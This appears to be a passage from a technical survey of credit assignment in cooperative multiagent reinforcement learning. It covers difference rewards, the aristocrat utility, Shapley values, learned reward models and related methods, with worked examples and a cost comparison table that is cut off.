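*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies this to a team whose members improve one at a time. If each agent switches actions only when the switch raises its own reward, every switch also raises $G$. If the number of joint actions is finite, the switching must end at a joint action that no agent can improve alone, though it may not be the best one.

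Since every choice of $h_i$ gives the same alignment, the designer can choose it purely to reduce noise. Setting $h_i=0$ gives $G$ itself.

### Clamping an agent's action

The simplest useful choice is the value $G$ would have had if agent $i$ had taken a fixed default action $c_i$:

$$D_i(a)=G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(c_i,a_{-i}).$$

This is the difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer call the Wonderful Life Utility, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees what his town would have been like without him. Replacing the action with $c_i$ is called clamping.

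Wolpert and Tumer illustrate clamping with four players who each have three possible moves. Each row of the matrix below is one player, with a 1 in the column of the move that the player made. The designer clamps player 2, who made move 3, to a null action and then to an average action:

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{actual moves}}
\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{null action}}
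\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\\tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{average action}}
$$

The column totals are the numbers of players who made each move. They are 2, 1 and 1 in the actual game, 2, 1 and 0 with the null action, and 2⅓, 1⅓ and ⅓ with the average action. The designer can use the average action as long as $G$ can be calculated for it, even though no player can make a third of each move. The default could also be an ordinary move, such as move 1.

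In the plus-or-minus-one game, clamping gives $D_i=a_i-c_i$, which contains no cross-agent noise for any default $c_i$. The road example is harder because each vehicle's effect depends on how many others are on the main road. If $y$ of the other 99 vehicles are on the main road and the default is the side road, agent $i$ earns 0 for taking the side road and $59.4-1.2y$ for taking the main road. When the others take the main road with probability 0.7, the reward for taking it has a mean of $-23.8$ and a standard deviation of 5.5. One trip on the main road is therefore usually enough to learn that it is the worse choice for the group. An agent that received $G$ needed about 335 episodes to learn this, and one that received its own travel time learned to prefer the main road.

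The designer could also clamp agent $i$ to absence, by taking its vehicle off both roads in the counterfactual. The agent then earns $-60$ for taking the side road and $-(0.6+1.2y)$ for taking the main road, which is the negative of the sum of its travel time and the delay it causes others. This is the same as charging it a toll for the congestion it adds.

Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, note that difference utilities resemble Vickrey tolls and the Groves mechanism, a payment scheme from economics. A Groves mechanism has to induce people to report their preferences truthfully, but this problem does not arise when the designer writes the agents' rewards.

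Clamping an agent's action to all zeros does not always amount to removing the agent. In a simulation in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, by Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, each agent used three of four music formats, and its action was the format it left out. Clamping that action to zero therefore meant that the agent used all four formats.

### Deriving the aristocrat utility

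Agent $i$'s own effect on its reward is the same for every difference utility, because $h_i$ cancels. The $h_i$ that gives the lowest opacity is therefore the one that minimizes the other agents' effect on that reward.

The calculation is easier with variances than with the absolute changes in the definition of opacity. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, use a version of learnability based on variance. Let agent $i$ take action $a_i$ with probability $\pi_i(a_i)$, independently of the others. The noise to minimize is

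$$N=\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i)\,\mathrm{Var}_{a_{-i}}\big[G(a_i,a_{-i})-h_i(a_{-i})\big].$$

Let $\bar G(a_{-i})$ be the average of $G$ over agent $i$'s possible actions, with the others' actions fixed, and write $h_i=\bar G+e$, where $e$ can be any function of $a_{-i}$. Expanding the variance gives

$$N=\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i)\,\mathrm{Var}_{a_{-i}}\big[G(a_i,a_{-i})-\bar G(a_{-i})\big]+\mathrm{Var}_{a_{-i}}\big[e(a_{-i})\big].$$

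There is no cross term because $G-\bar G$ averages to zero over agent $i$'s actions, whatever the others do. The designer controls only $e$, so the noise is lowest when $e$ is constant. Setting it to zero gives the aristocrat utility:

$$AU_i(a)=G(a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i')\,G(a_i',a_{-i}).$$

Wolpert and Tumer reach the same formula for expected opacity itself, under what they call "usually benign approximations". The name "aristocrat utility" loosely refers to comparing an agent's actual action with its average one.

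The noise that remains in the aristocrat utility comes from interactions, because the value of agent $i$'s action depends on what the others do.

Clamping to a fixed action instead adds the variance of $e$ to the reward. When an agent has two equally likely actions and the default is one of them, this extra variance equals the variance of the aristocrat utility, so the difference reward has twice the variance and needs twice as many episodes. This increase is small compared with the improvement over $G$ in the road example.

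The aristocrat utility averages over agent $i$'s own actions and holds the other agents' actions fixed, whereas the own-value estimator in Kuba and colleagues' analysis averages over the other agents' actions and holds agent $i$'s fixed.

### Three agents and two sites

Three agents each choose one of two sites to visit. Site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 6, and $G$ counts each visited site once, however many agents go there. Agents 1 and 2 choose A and agent 3 chooses B, so $G=16$.

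With absence as the default, agent 3's difference reward is 6, because without agent 3 nobody would visit B and $G$ would fall from 16 to 10. Agents 1 and 2 each have a difference reward of 0, because if either were absent, the other would still visit A and $G$ would still be 16.

For the aristocrat utility, suppose each agent is equally likely to choose either site. With the other two at A, agent 3 produces 16 by going to B and 10 by going to A, an average of 13. Its reward for going to B is $16-13=3$.

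| Agent reward | Agents 1 and 2, each | Agent 3 at B | Agent 3 if it had gone to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G$ | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Difference reward, default is absence | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Difference reward, default is site A | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Difference reward, default is site B | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Aristocrat utility, even odds | 0 | 3 | −3 |

Under every reward in the table, agent 3 receives 6 more for choosing B than for choosing A, so a reward of 0 or 3 is meaningful only relative to the reward for its other action. A local reward equal to the value of the visited site would give agent 3 a reward of 6 at B and 10 at A, so it would favor A, where it adds nothing to the global reward.

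The zeros for agents 1 and 2 mean that either could leave without lowering $G$. If both left together, $G$ would fall to 6, but each difference reward measures the effect of only one agent's departure.

### A reward that depends on the agent's own habits

The aristocrat utility has a self-consistency problem. Its formula uses the agent's current action probabilities, which change as the agent learns from it. A reward based on the old probabilities is then no longer the agent's aristocrat utility.

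In the site example, if agent 3 chooses B with probability $p$, it earns $6(1-p)$ for B and $-6p$ for A. The gap is always 6, but both rewards fall as $p$ rises, which can mislead an agent that compares averages of past rewards. If three actions would produce a $G$ of 10, 14 and 16, an agent that almost always takes the worst action earns about 4 when it tries the middle one. Once it almost always takes the best action, it earns about 0 for that action. Its average reward could therefore be higher for the middle action than for the best one.

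Tumer and Agogino avoid the problem by treating every action as equally likely throughout training. The reward is still factored, because an average with fixed weights does not depend on the action the agent takes. Wrong probabilities therefore add noise to the reward but do not affect its alignment with the global reward.

Wolpert and Tumer's other solution is to clamp each agent to its average action. The aristocrat utility subtracts the average of $G$ over the agent's actions, while this reward subtracts $G$ evaluated at the average action:

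$$\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i')\,G(a_i',a_{-i})\;\approx\;G\Big(\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i')\,a_i',\;a_{-i}\Big).$$

Physicists call this kind of replacement a mean-field approximation. It is exact if $G$ changes linearly as the agent moves from one action to another, and it should work well if $G$ is fairly smooth.

Wolpert and Tumer used it in a version of the El Farol bar problem, where each agent picks one of seven nights to go to a bar. If $x_k$ agents attend on night $k$, then $G=\sum_k x_k e^{-x_k/c}$, so nights that are nearly empty or badly crowded add little. If $c=3$ and 59 of 60 agents are spread evenly over the week, adding the last agent's visit on a random night lowers $G$ by 0.101 on average, while splitting that visit equally across the seven nights lowers it by 0.108. The approximation is therefore off by about 7%.

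When $G$ has sharp steps, the result depends on how the designer extends $G$ to fractional actions. If half a visit to B counts for half of B's value, clamping agent 3 to half a visit to each site gives a $G$ of 13 and matches the aristocrat utility exactly. If any fraction of a visit counts for the full value, the clamped $G$ is 16, and agent 3 receives 0 at B and $-6$ at A.

The agents' typical actions also change during training. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer clamped every agent to the same uniform average, and expected this to be more accurate early in training, before the agents specialized. Clamping to the average also requires more information. In the bar problem, it requires the attendance on all seven nights, whereas clamping to absence requires only the attendance on the night the agent chose.

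### Actions with later effects

In tasks with many steps, agent $i$'s action can change what other agents do later, so $h_i$ may depend on that action. For example, agent 1 might open a gate that lets agent 2 go through and collect a sample worth 10. If the designer removes only agent 1 from the record of events, agent 2 still has the sample, so agent 1's difference reward is 0. Opening the gate raised $G$ without raising agent 1's reward, so the reward is not factored.

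Garrido-Merchán proves that difference rewards leave the equilibria unchanged in one-step games. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that there must be tasks where difference rewards alter the equilibria. The proof's restriction to one-step games may explain this apparent disagreement.

Wolpert and Tumer's *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains* deals with later effects by clamping agent $i$'s effect set, which is everything its action can influence, including the later states of other agents. In the gate example, the designer would clamp agent 2's later states too, and agent 1 would earn 10. The clamped history doesn't have to be physically possible, so the designer needs to know $G$, the actual history and the effect set, but not what would have happened without agent 1.

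However, effect sets can be large. If one agent's action eventually influences every other agent, clamping its effect set removes almost all of the others' behaviour from the subtracted term, and the reward becomes about as noisy as $G$.

When agents do not influence each other's movements, difference rewards can handle delay without this complication. In Tumer and Agogino's example, two agents collect tokens worth 10 and 5. Agent 2 takes the larger token one step before agent 1 would have reached it. Its difference reward is 10 at that step and $-10$ at the next, when agent 1 would otherwise have collected the token, so the total is 0. Collecting the smaller token instead would earn it 5 and raise the team's total from 10 to 15. If agent 2 were rewarded only for the tokens it collected, it would keep taking the larger one.

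### When one agent is not enough

Suppose a site adds 10 to $G$, but only if at least two agents visit it. If one agent visits alone, $G$ is the same as it would be without that agent, so its difference reward is 0, no more than it would receive for staying home. The reward contains no noise, but the agent can't learn from it that the visit was half of a valuable joint action.

No other factored reward would help, because a factored reward must be the same for two of an agent's actions whenever $G$ is the same for both. The aristocrat utility is therefore 0 as well.

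Researchers call such tasks tightly coupled. Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, give the example of a table that takes three agents to move. An agent that tries to lift it before the others have discovered that action receives no feedback, even though lifting is the correct action.

Useful episodes quickly become rare as the required number of visitors rises. If ten agents each choose at random among ten sites, and a site needs three visitors, then in 17% of episodes an agent's visit decides whether the site produces a reward. If the site needs six, this happens in fewer than one episode in a thousand.

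Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, propose imagining the missing partners. The reward compares $G$ with the value it would have if $m$ copies of agent $i$ were helping:

$$D_i^{++}(m)=\frac{G(a\text{ plus }m\text{ copies of agent }i)-G(a)}{m}.$$

Setting $m=-1$ in the formula removes the agent and gives the ordinary difference reward. The method uses that reward if it is at least as large as the reward for the maximum number of copies. Otherwise, it adds copies one at a time until the reward rises. A lone visitor to a site worth 30 earns 15 if the site needs two more agents and 6 if it needs five more, so dividing by $m$ favours tasks closer to completion.

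This reward cannot be factored because it distinguishes between actions that give the same $G$. If two agents are alone at different sites that each need two visitors and are worth 10, $G$ is 0, but each agent receives 10 for its visit. If one joined the other, $G$ would rise to 10, but the agent that moved would still receive 10, so neither has a reason to move.

Zerbel and Tumer try to guide the agents by letting an outside supervisor choose the imaginary partners. Their agents have to surround a building, with one agent observing each side. When a lone agent finds a hexagonal building, the supervisor can supply partners that do nothing, which makes the reward 0. At a triangular building, it supplies partners that complete the task, which encourages the agent to return to a goal the team is more likely to reach.

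Copies also help little when a task requires different kinds of agents. In Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer's *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, each simulated rover learned which types of partner tended to produce a reward, then sampled imaginary partners accordingly. This performed over 40% better than choosing the types at random.

The more recent *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) presents a method that rewards each agent for its contribution to the team's exploration. The method focuses on situations where the agents' observations are strongly correlated, so that they search for joint actions together.

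### Adding hints through a potential

Potential-based reward shaping gives agents hints without changing the equilibria. The designer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ that represents how promising the state seems. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward. An agent could earn something for arriving alone at the two-visitor site and lose it on leaving.

Over an episode that ends in a state with zero potential, these additions cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state:

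$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent cannot change where it started, so the hints affect what it tries first but not which behaviour is best.

Devlin and colleagues combined potentials with difference rewards in two ways. DRiP adds a potential to the difference reward. Counterfactual as Potential (CaP) adds a potential to $G$ and uses the value of $G$ without agent $i$ as that potential. CaP requires no hand-written hints and keeps the equilibria of $G$. But the terms it adds cancel over an episode, so the total reward contains as much cross-agent noise as $G$ does. CaP outperformed $G$ alone in their tests, presumably because the potential guided early learning.

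DRiP's results were more striking but depended on the hints. In a task where 100 agents chose among five sections of a beach, DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. The hint in that test assigned each agent a section by its number, in a pattern close to the best solution. A hint that encouraged slight overcrowding everywhere led to worse final performance.

In a second task, four agents searched a large grid, and the potential only encouraged them to leave the centre, where they started. DRiP performed 196% better than difference rewards alone, which also did worse than local rewards. This is better evidence that a vague hint can help. With only four agents, though, the difficulty was more likely the size of the grid than cross-agent noise.

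### Credits that add up to the total

Difference rewards do not generally add up to $G$. Their sum is too small when agents are redundant. In the site example it is 6, while $G$ is 16, because neither of the agents at A receives credit for that site. When agents need each other, the sum is too large. For example, if a site worth 10 needs two visitors, each of them receives 10, for a total of 20.

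The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the total exactly. Let $v(C)$ be the gain in $G$ when the agents in group $C$ take their actual actions and the rest take their defaults, compared with everyone taking the default. Agent $i$'s Shapley value is its average contribution if the agents join one at a time in a random order:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\Big(v\big(P_\sigma\text{ with agent }i\big)-v\big(P_\sigma\big)\Big).$$

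The sum covers all $n!$ orders $\sigma$, and $P_\sigma$ is the group that joined before agent $i$ in that order. In the site example, agents 1 and 2 each arrive at A first in half of the orders, so each receives 5. Agent 3 receives 6, and the total is 16. Garrido-Merchán points out that the difference reward is agent $i$'s contribution when it joins last. The two methods give the same reward when the agents' contributions to $G$ are additive.

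Computing the Shapley value exactly means considering $2^{n-1}$ groups per agent, or about $6\times10^{29}$ for a team of 100, so researchers usually estimate it from a sample of random orders of the agents. A difference reward requires one counterfactual evaluation per agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which concerns teams of language models, removes one agent at a time rather than estimating Shapley values, partly because this avoids evaluating so many groups.

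The Shapley value divides what the team produced fairly among the agents, whereas a difference reward measures what would change if one agent acted differently. A fair division can be misaligned when used as an agent's reward. Suppose two agents are both at site A, worth 10, and nobody is at site B, now worth 4. Each agent has a Shapley value of 5. If one moved to B, $G$ would rise from 10 to 14, but that agent's Shapley value would fall to 4, so it would stay. With a difference reward it would move, because its reward would rise from 0 to 4.

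The agents' rewards do not have to add up to $G$, because a training program, unlike Holmstrom's team, has no fixed sum to divide. The total matters more in methods such as value decomposition, which treat the agents' credits as parts of the team's value.

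## When the counterfactual reward cannot be computed

Computing a difference reward requires the value of $G$ for a joint action that never happened. For junction 37, this is the number of vehicles that would have arrived if its lights had used the default setting and the other 99 junctions had kept their actual settings. A city can count arrivals but may have no formula that predicts them from the lights. The agent at junction 37 may also be unable to observe the other junctions. Even with a formula for scoring any outcome and a full record of every light, the city can't rerun the rush hour with one setting changed to get the outcome it would need to score.

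Each of the following methods approximates some of this missing information, and most are therefore not exactly aligned with $G$.

### When agents see only some of the others

Tumer and Agogino, in *Overcoming Communication Restrictions in Collectives*, propose four rewards for agents that can communicate with only part of the team. Each reward is the difference between two values of $G$. The first is either the true $G$, broadcast to every agent as a single number, or the agent's own calculation from what it can see. The agent always calculates the second itself. In its calculations, it either leaves out the agents it can't see ("truncated") or fills in their actions from those of the agents it can see ("estimated").

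In the table, $v$ stands for the actions of the visible agents, $\hat u$ for the estimated actions of the hidden ones, and $\varnothing$ for no action. The last column is for the plus-or-minus-one game with 101 agents, when agent $i$ can see 10 of the other 100. In that game, $G$ has a noise variance of 100.

| Reward | Formula | Factored | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast/truncated | $G(a)-G(\varnothing,v,\varnothing)$ | Yes | 90 |
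| Broadcast/estimated | $G(a)-G(\varnothing,v,\hat u)$ | Yes | 900 |
| Truncated/truncated | $G(a_i,v,\varnothing)-G(\varnothing,v,\varnothing)$ | Not in general | 0 |
| Estimated/estimated | $G(a_i,v,\hat u)-G(\varnothing,v,\hat u)$ | Not in general | 0 |

The variance reaches 900 because the estimate adds noise. The agent assumes that the 90 hidden agents behave like the 10 visible ones, so it subtracts nine times the visible sum as its guess for the hidden sum. Since the agents choose independently, this guess is uncorrelated with the actual hidden sum, and its variance of $81\times10=810$ adds to the 90 already there. The guess cancels out if both terms use the same one.

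When $G$ is a sum, the two rewards without noise are also perfectly aligned, but with congestion they can be misaligned. Suppose $x$ agents attending a bar on one night add $xe^{-x/5}$ to $G$, so the best attendance is 5. Eight others attend, and agent $i$ can see four of them. If $i$ ignores the four it can't see, attending seems to raise $G$ by 0.04, but it actually lowers $G$ by 0.13. Doubling the visible count would give the right answer, but only because $i$ happens to see exactly half of the others.

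Tumer and Agogino tested the four rewards in a congestion game with 100 agents, over 1,000 episodes and 25 runs, and varied the share of the team that each agent could communicate with. Agents estimated the full counts by scaling up the counts they could see, as in the bar example. The estimated/estimated reward performed best at most levels of communication, finishing up to 75% closer to the optimum than rewards that used the same information. Below about 10% communication, the broadcast rewards did better, because the subtracted term was so small that agents were in effect learning from $G$. The broadcast/truncated reward did worse at 50% communication than at 5%, because at 50% the subtracted term was large enough to affect the reward but too inaccurate to cancel any noise.

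The truncated/truncated reward did worst overall. With 70% communication, performance rose at first and then fell for the rest of the run, as the agents became better at earning a misaligned reward. Yet a misaligned reward of the same form beat its aligned counterpart in Wolpert and Lawson's simulations. The results probably differ because hiding part of the system reverses the ranking of two actions more often in some tasks than in others. In Wolpert and Lawson's task, the reward stayed about 90% factored, whereas in a congestion game hidden agents can make a crowded choice look empty.

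### Learning a model of the global reward

If $G$ has no known formula, a designer can fit a model of it to data and evaluate the model at the default action. Proper and Tumer (2012) did this for air traffic in *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*. The agents were meter fixes, points in the airspace around busy airports, and each chose how far apart to keep the aircraft passing through it. $G$ was minus the total minutes of delay, minus five times a penalty for exceeding the airports' capacity.

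Proper and Tumer gave each airport two small neural networks, one to predict delay and one to predict the congestion penalty, from the actions of the meter fixes around it. They trained the networks in advance on 10,000 random examples. Adding up the predictions gave a model $\hat G$, and each agent's reward was

$$\hat D_i(a)=\hat G(a_i,a_{-i})-\hat G(c_i,a_{-i}),$$

where the default $c_i$ imposed no separation at all.

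In a simulation of US airspace, this reward clearly outperformed both $G$ and a local reward. The advantage was larger in an artificial airspace with 400 airports, 395 agents and 14,295 flights. Agents trained on $\hat G$ alone, as a check on the model, did about as well as agents trained on the true $G$ in the US simulation and slightly worse in the larger one.

The simulator reported delay and congestion separately for each airport, so the networks learned from more than the global reward. The lower bound that Bagnell and Ng proved for learning from $G$ alone therefore does not apply. A follow-up paper, *Multiagent Learning with a Noisy Global Reward Signal* (Proper and Tumer, 2013), reports nearly 200% more reward than learning from $G$ in a bar problem, and 25% lower costs in air traffic. It shows that the model can also be learned during training, and that linear functions can replace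 neural networks.

### How errors in the model affect learning

The plus-or-minus-one game shows which errors matter. Suppose agent $i$ receives the true $G$ minus the model's value for its absence, and the model is too high by $e$. The other agents' choices cancel, which leaves

$$\hat D_i=G(a)-\big[G(\varnothing,a_{-i})+e\big]=a_i-e.$$

With no error, the agent earns 1 for choosing $+1$ and $-1$ for choosing $-1$, a gap of 2.

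| Error $e$ | Reward for $+1$ | Reward for $-1$ | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | −2 | −4 | $+1$ is better by 2 |
| 3 or −3, depending on the other agents | −2 or 4 | −4 or 2 | $+1$ is better by 2 on average |
| 3 after $+1$, 0 after $-1$ | −2 | −1 | $-1$ is better by 1 |

A constant error shifts both rewards equally, so it cannot change which action looks better. It does add noise to a policy-gradient estimate, which becomes $1-ea_i$ with variance $e^2=9$, but subtracting a constant baseline removes all of that noise.

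An error that depends on the other agents also leaves the reward factored. If the error is equally likely to be 3 or −3, the variance is again 9, and a baseline cannot remove it. The agent then needs 36 episodes by the two-standard-deviation test, as many as an agent in a team of 10 that learns from $G$. If the model always predicts zero, its error is minus the sum of the other agents' choices, and the variance is $n-1$, the same as when the agent learns from $G$.

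An error can make the agent learn the wrong behaviour only if it varies with the agent's own action. In this game, the agent learns the wrong action when the error after $+1$ exceeds the error after $-1$ by more than 2, the agent's true effect on $G$. More data from the same model would only strengthen the agent's preference for the wrong action.

The model's error at a fixed default action can still depend on what the agent actually did if the agent's action affects the model's inputs. For example, a traffic model might use queues measured a few seconds after the lights change, when junction 37 has already altered them. A designer can avoid this by giving the model only information from before the agent acted.

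Proper and Tumer's reward has a different weakness. It uses the model in both terms, so any error that depends only on the other agents cancels, but the model's error about the agent's own effect remains. Suppose a linear model of the plus-or-minus-one game gives agent $i$'s action a weight of $w_i$ instead of 1. If the default is for the agent to be absent, its reward is $w_ia_i$. This reward is noiseless, and the agent learns the right action from it if $w_i$ is positive and the wrong one if $w_i$ is negative.

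A model can predict $G$ well and still get such weights wrong. If it predicts 2,000 arrivals to within 1%, it may be off by 20, while junction 37's choice changes the total by only 3. Good overall accuracy, like that of $\hat G$ in the airspace test, therefore does not guarantee good difference rewards, which require the errors at the actual action and at the default to be nearly the same.

### One small model per agent

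A model of the whole team needs everyone's actions as input. Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, removed that requirement. Each agent keeps its own estimate $\hat G_i$ of how $G$ depends on its own state and action. After each step, it receives the broadcast value of $G$, updates the estimate for the action it took, and gives itself the reward

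$$\hat D_i=G(a)-\hat G_i(c_i).$$

In tasks with states, the second term also uses a fixed default state.

In a bar problem with 1,000 agents and 10 nights, agents trained with this reward performed almost 10 times as well as agents trained with $G$. They learned more slowly than agents trained with the exact difference reward but reached nearly the same final performance. In a version of the rover task, teams of 10 trained with this reward reached 88% of the performance of teams trained with the exact difference reward and beat teams trained with $G$ by 23%. For teams of 100, the figures were 79% and 49%.

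These gains are hard to attribute to removing cross-agent noise. The subtracted term is a slowly changing baseline that does not depend on what the other agents have just done, so it cannot cancel their effect on the current $G$. In the plus-or-minus-one game, $\hat G_i(c_i)$ settles near $c_i$, and the reward still has a noise variance of $n-1$. Colby and colleagues argue that each agent's estimate becomes less noisy as the other agents' policies converge, but that convergence also reduces the noise in $G$ itself.

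A baseline can still help an agent that keeps a table of action values. If the table starts at zero and $G$ is always positive, the first action an agent tries looks better than all the others, and subtracting a typical value of $G$ corrects this. The bar problem is also unusual because a method that makes most agents choose the same night may score well even if its estimates of individual effects are poor. Each night had a capacity of 10, so the best arrangement puts 10 agents on each of nine nights and the remaining 910 on the tenth.

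The rover experiments used an evolutionary algorithm in which each agent had a population of candidate policies and each candidate kept its own model. A candidate whose model underestimates the default value scores higher for the same behaviour. Because this error differs between candidates, it can cause the algorithm to select the wrong one, as in the last row of the table above.

Colby and colleagues also sampled a million random situations and found that the estimates were factored with $G$ in 94% of them with 10 agents and 78% with 100 agents. Performance fell along with factoredness, but they note that more research is needed before drawing conclusions.

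### Later effects without rerunning the world

Sometimes the designer knows how to score an outcome, but finding the counterfactual outcome would mean running the system again for each agent. Wolpert and Lawson avoid this by editing the observed outcome. In their linear version, the agents' starting actions $a$ produce a final state $x=Ca$, where column $C_i$ of the matrix lists the effect of one unit of agent $i$'s action on every part of the system. Without agent $i$, the final state would have been

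$$x^{-i}=x-a_iC_i.$$

If one unit of an agent's action adds 2 to one component of the outcome and 1 to another, and the agent chose 3, the designer subtracts 6 from the first component and 3 from the second. The result, $x^{-i}$, is exact, and calculating it requires only the outcome, the agent's action and one column of $C$. The difference reward is $G(x)-G(x^{-i})$.

When pairs of actions interact, the designer has to subtract one term for every pair that includes agent $i$, or about $n$ terms instead of one. For smooth dynamics in general, Wolpert and Lawson use the first term of a Taylor series:

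$$x^{-i}\approx x+(c_i-a_i)\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i}.$$

Suppose one component of the outcome is the square of agent $i$'s number, and the agent raised that number from 1 to 1.1. The observed value is 1.21 and the slope there is 2.2, so the estimated value without the increase is $1.21-0.1\times 2.2=0.99$, while the true value is 1. The error is the square of the step, so it is small when the action is small. The estimate requires differentiable dynamics but not a differentiable $G$.

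Wolpert and Lawson tested the Taylor method with 50 agents on a task where most directions of change lowered $G$. With the full version of the reward, the team still improved, while agents that received $G$ lowered it over time. The method needs a good model of the agent's own influence, because an error in $C_i$ is multiplied by $a_i$, so it varies with the agent's action and can mislead the agent.

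In *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer and Agogino had a full record of events but needed a reward at every step, because their token-collecting agents learned sequences of moves across a grid. Let $G_t$ be the total value the team has collected by step $t$, and let $G_t^{-i}$ be the total after deleting agent $i$'s path from the record. The agent's reward at step $t$ is

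$$(G_t-G_{t-1})-(G_t^{-i}-G_{t-1}^{-i}).$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the difference reward for the whole path. Computing them takes only the agents' recorded positions and the token values, so the episode doesn't have to be rerun.

The aristocrat utility is harder to extend to multiple time steps. With four moves at each of 20 steps, computing it would mean averaging over $4^{20}$ paths, or about a trillion. Tumer and Agogino instead average over the moves the agent could have made at the latest step. They use the same shortcut when clamping an agent to its average action.

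With 40 agents and the most valuable tokens in one corner, agents whose rewards were computed by clamping them to their average action collected tokens almost optimally. Agents rewarded only for their own tokens did worse than random because they all headed for the same corner. When Tumer and Agogino increased the team from 10 to 100 agents and enlarged the grid to match, results with $G$ deteriorated rapidly, but results with the difference and aristocrat utilities barely changed. Deleting an agent's path to compute the counterfactual would not work for cars in traffic, because they alter each other's movements.

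### Exploring in private

Agents can come to rely on one another's random exploration, as HolmesParker and colleagues argued, and an exact difference reward does not prevent this. Their CLEAN rewards (short for Coordinated Learning without Exploratory Action Noise) move exploration out of the real system. Every agent takes the action it currently considers best, which gives the greedy joint action $a^*$. Each agent then picks a random alternative $a_i'$ and calculates

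$$C_i=G(a_i',a^*_{-i})-G(c_i,a^*_{-i}).$$

The agent credits this reward to the alternative, which it never took. In the plus-or-minus-one game with $c_i=-1$, the reward credited to $+1$ is exactly 2, and the calculation does not include other agents' exploratory choices.

*Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning* (Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem. Its agents explored 10% of the time in training, and after training the team performed best when about 10% of its members were still acting at random.

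The exact calculation requires the formula for $G$ and every agent's greedy action, so Colby and colleagues also developed a learned version. Each agent estimates $G$ from its own action and the broadcast value, then compares its estimates for the alternative and the default. In the simplest published form, the agent updates only the estimate for the action it took. Its estimates for untried actions therefore keep their initial values, which probably affect what it tries.

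In one test, each agent decided whether to include an imperfect sensor in a group, and the aim was for the sensors' errors to cancel. The learned version beat both $G$ and the exact difference reward at every team size from 100 to 5,000.

In a second test, 1,000 agents each chose a whole number from 0 upwards, and $G$ was $xe^{-(x-200)^2/400^2}$, where $x$ is the sum of their choices. With 15 numbers to choose from, the learned version performed 94% as well as exact CLEAN rewards and beat difference rewards. With only 10 numbers, it performed 75% as well as exact CLEAN rewards and 78% as well as difference rewards.

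A rough calculation suggests why the number of choices mattered so much. $G$ is highest, at about 312, when the sum is 400. With 10% exploration, about 100 agents choose at random. If there are 10 numbers, these agents add about 450 to the sum, and $G$ is about 304 if the rest choose 0. With 15 numbers they add about 700, and $G$ is at most about 147, whatever the others choose. In public, exploration therefore lowered the best achievable $G$ only slightly with 10 numbers, but by more than half with 15.

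Private exploration can make a team overcorrect, because each agent assumes that the others will keep their current actions. Suppose the team needs 50 of 100 agents to be active and only 40 are. Each of the 60 inactive agents correctly calculates that joining would help, but if they all join, the team overshoots by 50. In some tests, the learned version beat exact CLEAN rewards, which Colby and colleagues attribute to the agents' estimates differing, so that fewer of them switched at once. A designer could get the same benefit more directly by letting only a few randomly chosen agents update their policies at a time.

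### Separating effects with successor features

Kim and colleagues try to identify which parts of the predicted future an agent is responsible for, instead of querying a default action. Suppose a list of features $\phi$ describes the current situation, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\phi\cdot w$. Successor features $\psi$ are the expected discounted totals of those features over the future, so $\psi\cdot w$ is the expected return.

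The method learns a number $\beta_k$ between 0 and 1 for each feature, which is the share of that feature attributed to the agent. The remainder belongs to the rest of the team. Subtracting it from a central estimate $V_G$ of the team's value gives the agent's own value:

$$V_i=V_G-\sum_k(1-\beta_k)\,\psi_kw_k.$$

For example, suppose the team's value is 20 and two features are worth 10 and 6. If the agent's shares are 0.9 and 0.2, the subtracted part is $1+4.8=5.8$, which leaves the agent 14.2. Every share starts at 1, so the agent begins with the team's full value. Training then gradually adjusts the shares to increase an estimate of learnability.

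Kim and colleagues compared this method with six others on battles in the game StarCraft II. It matched most of them in the two easy battles and was the only method to win regularly in two harder battles, one with 27 agents. It was slower than several alternatives in a simple task with three agents, presumably because learning the features takes time. In the StarCraft battles, the learned shares filtered out information about distant enemies more heavily than about enemies an agent could attack.

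Without the shares, training was less stable in a separate capture-the-flag game. Learnability rose during training while factoredness fell slightly. That decline is a foreseeable risk because the objective for the shares has no term for alignment. The subtracted value also comes from the agent's own observations, which its earlier actions influence, so errors in that value can mislead the agent.

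### What each method costs

The table compares the work per step for a team of $n$ agents. It has separate counts for runs of the world and evaluations of $G$, because scoring a known outcome usually takes much less work than producing one.

| Method | Runs of the world | Evaluations of $G$ | Queries to learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact difference reward by rerunning | $n+1$ | $n+1$ | 0 |
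| Edited outcomes (linear or Taylor) | 1 | $n+1$ | 0 |
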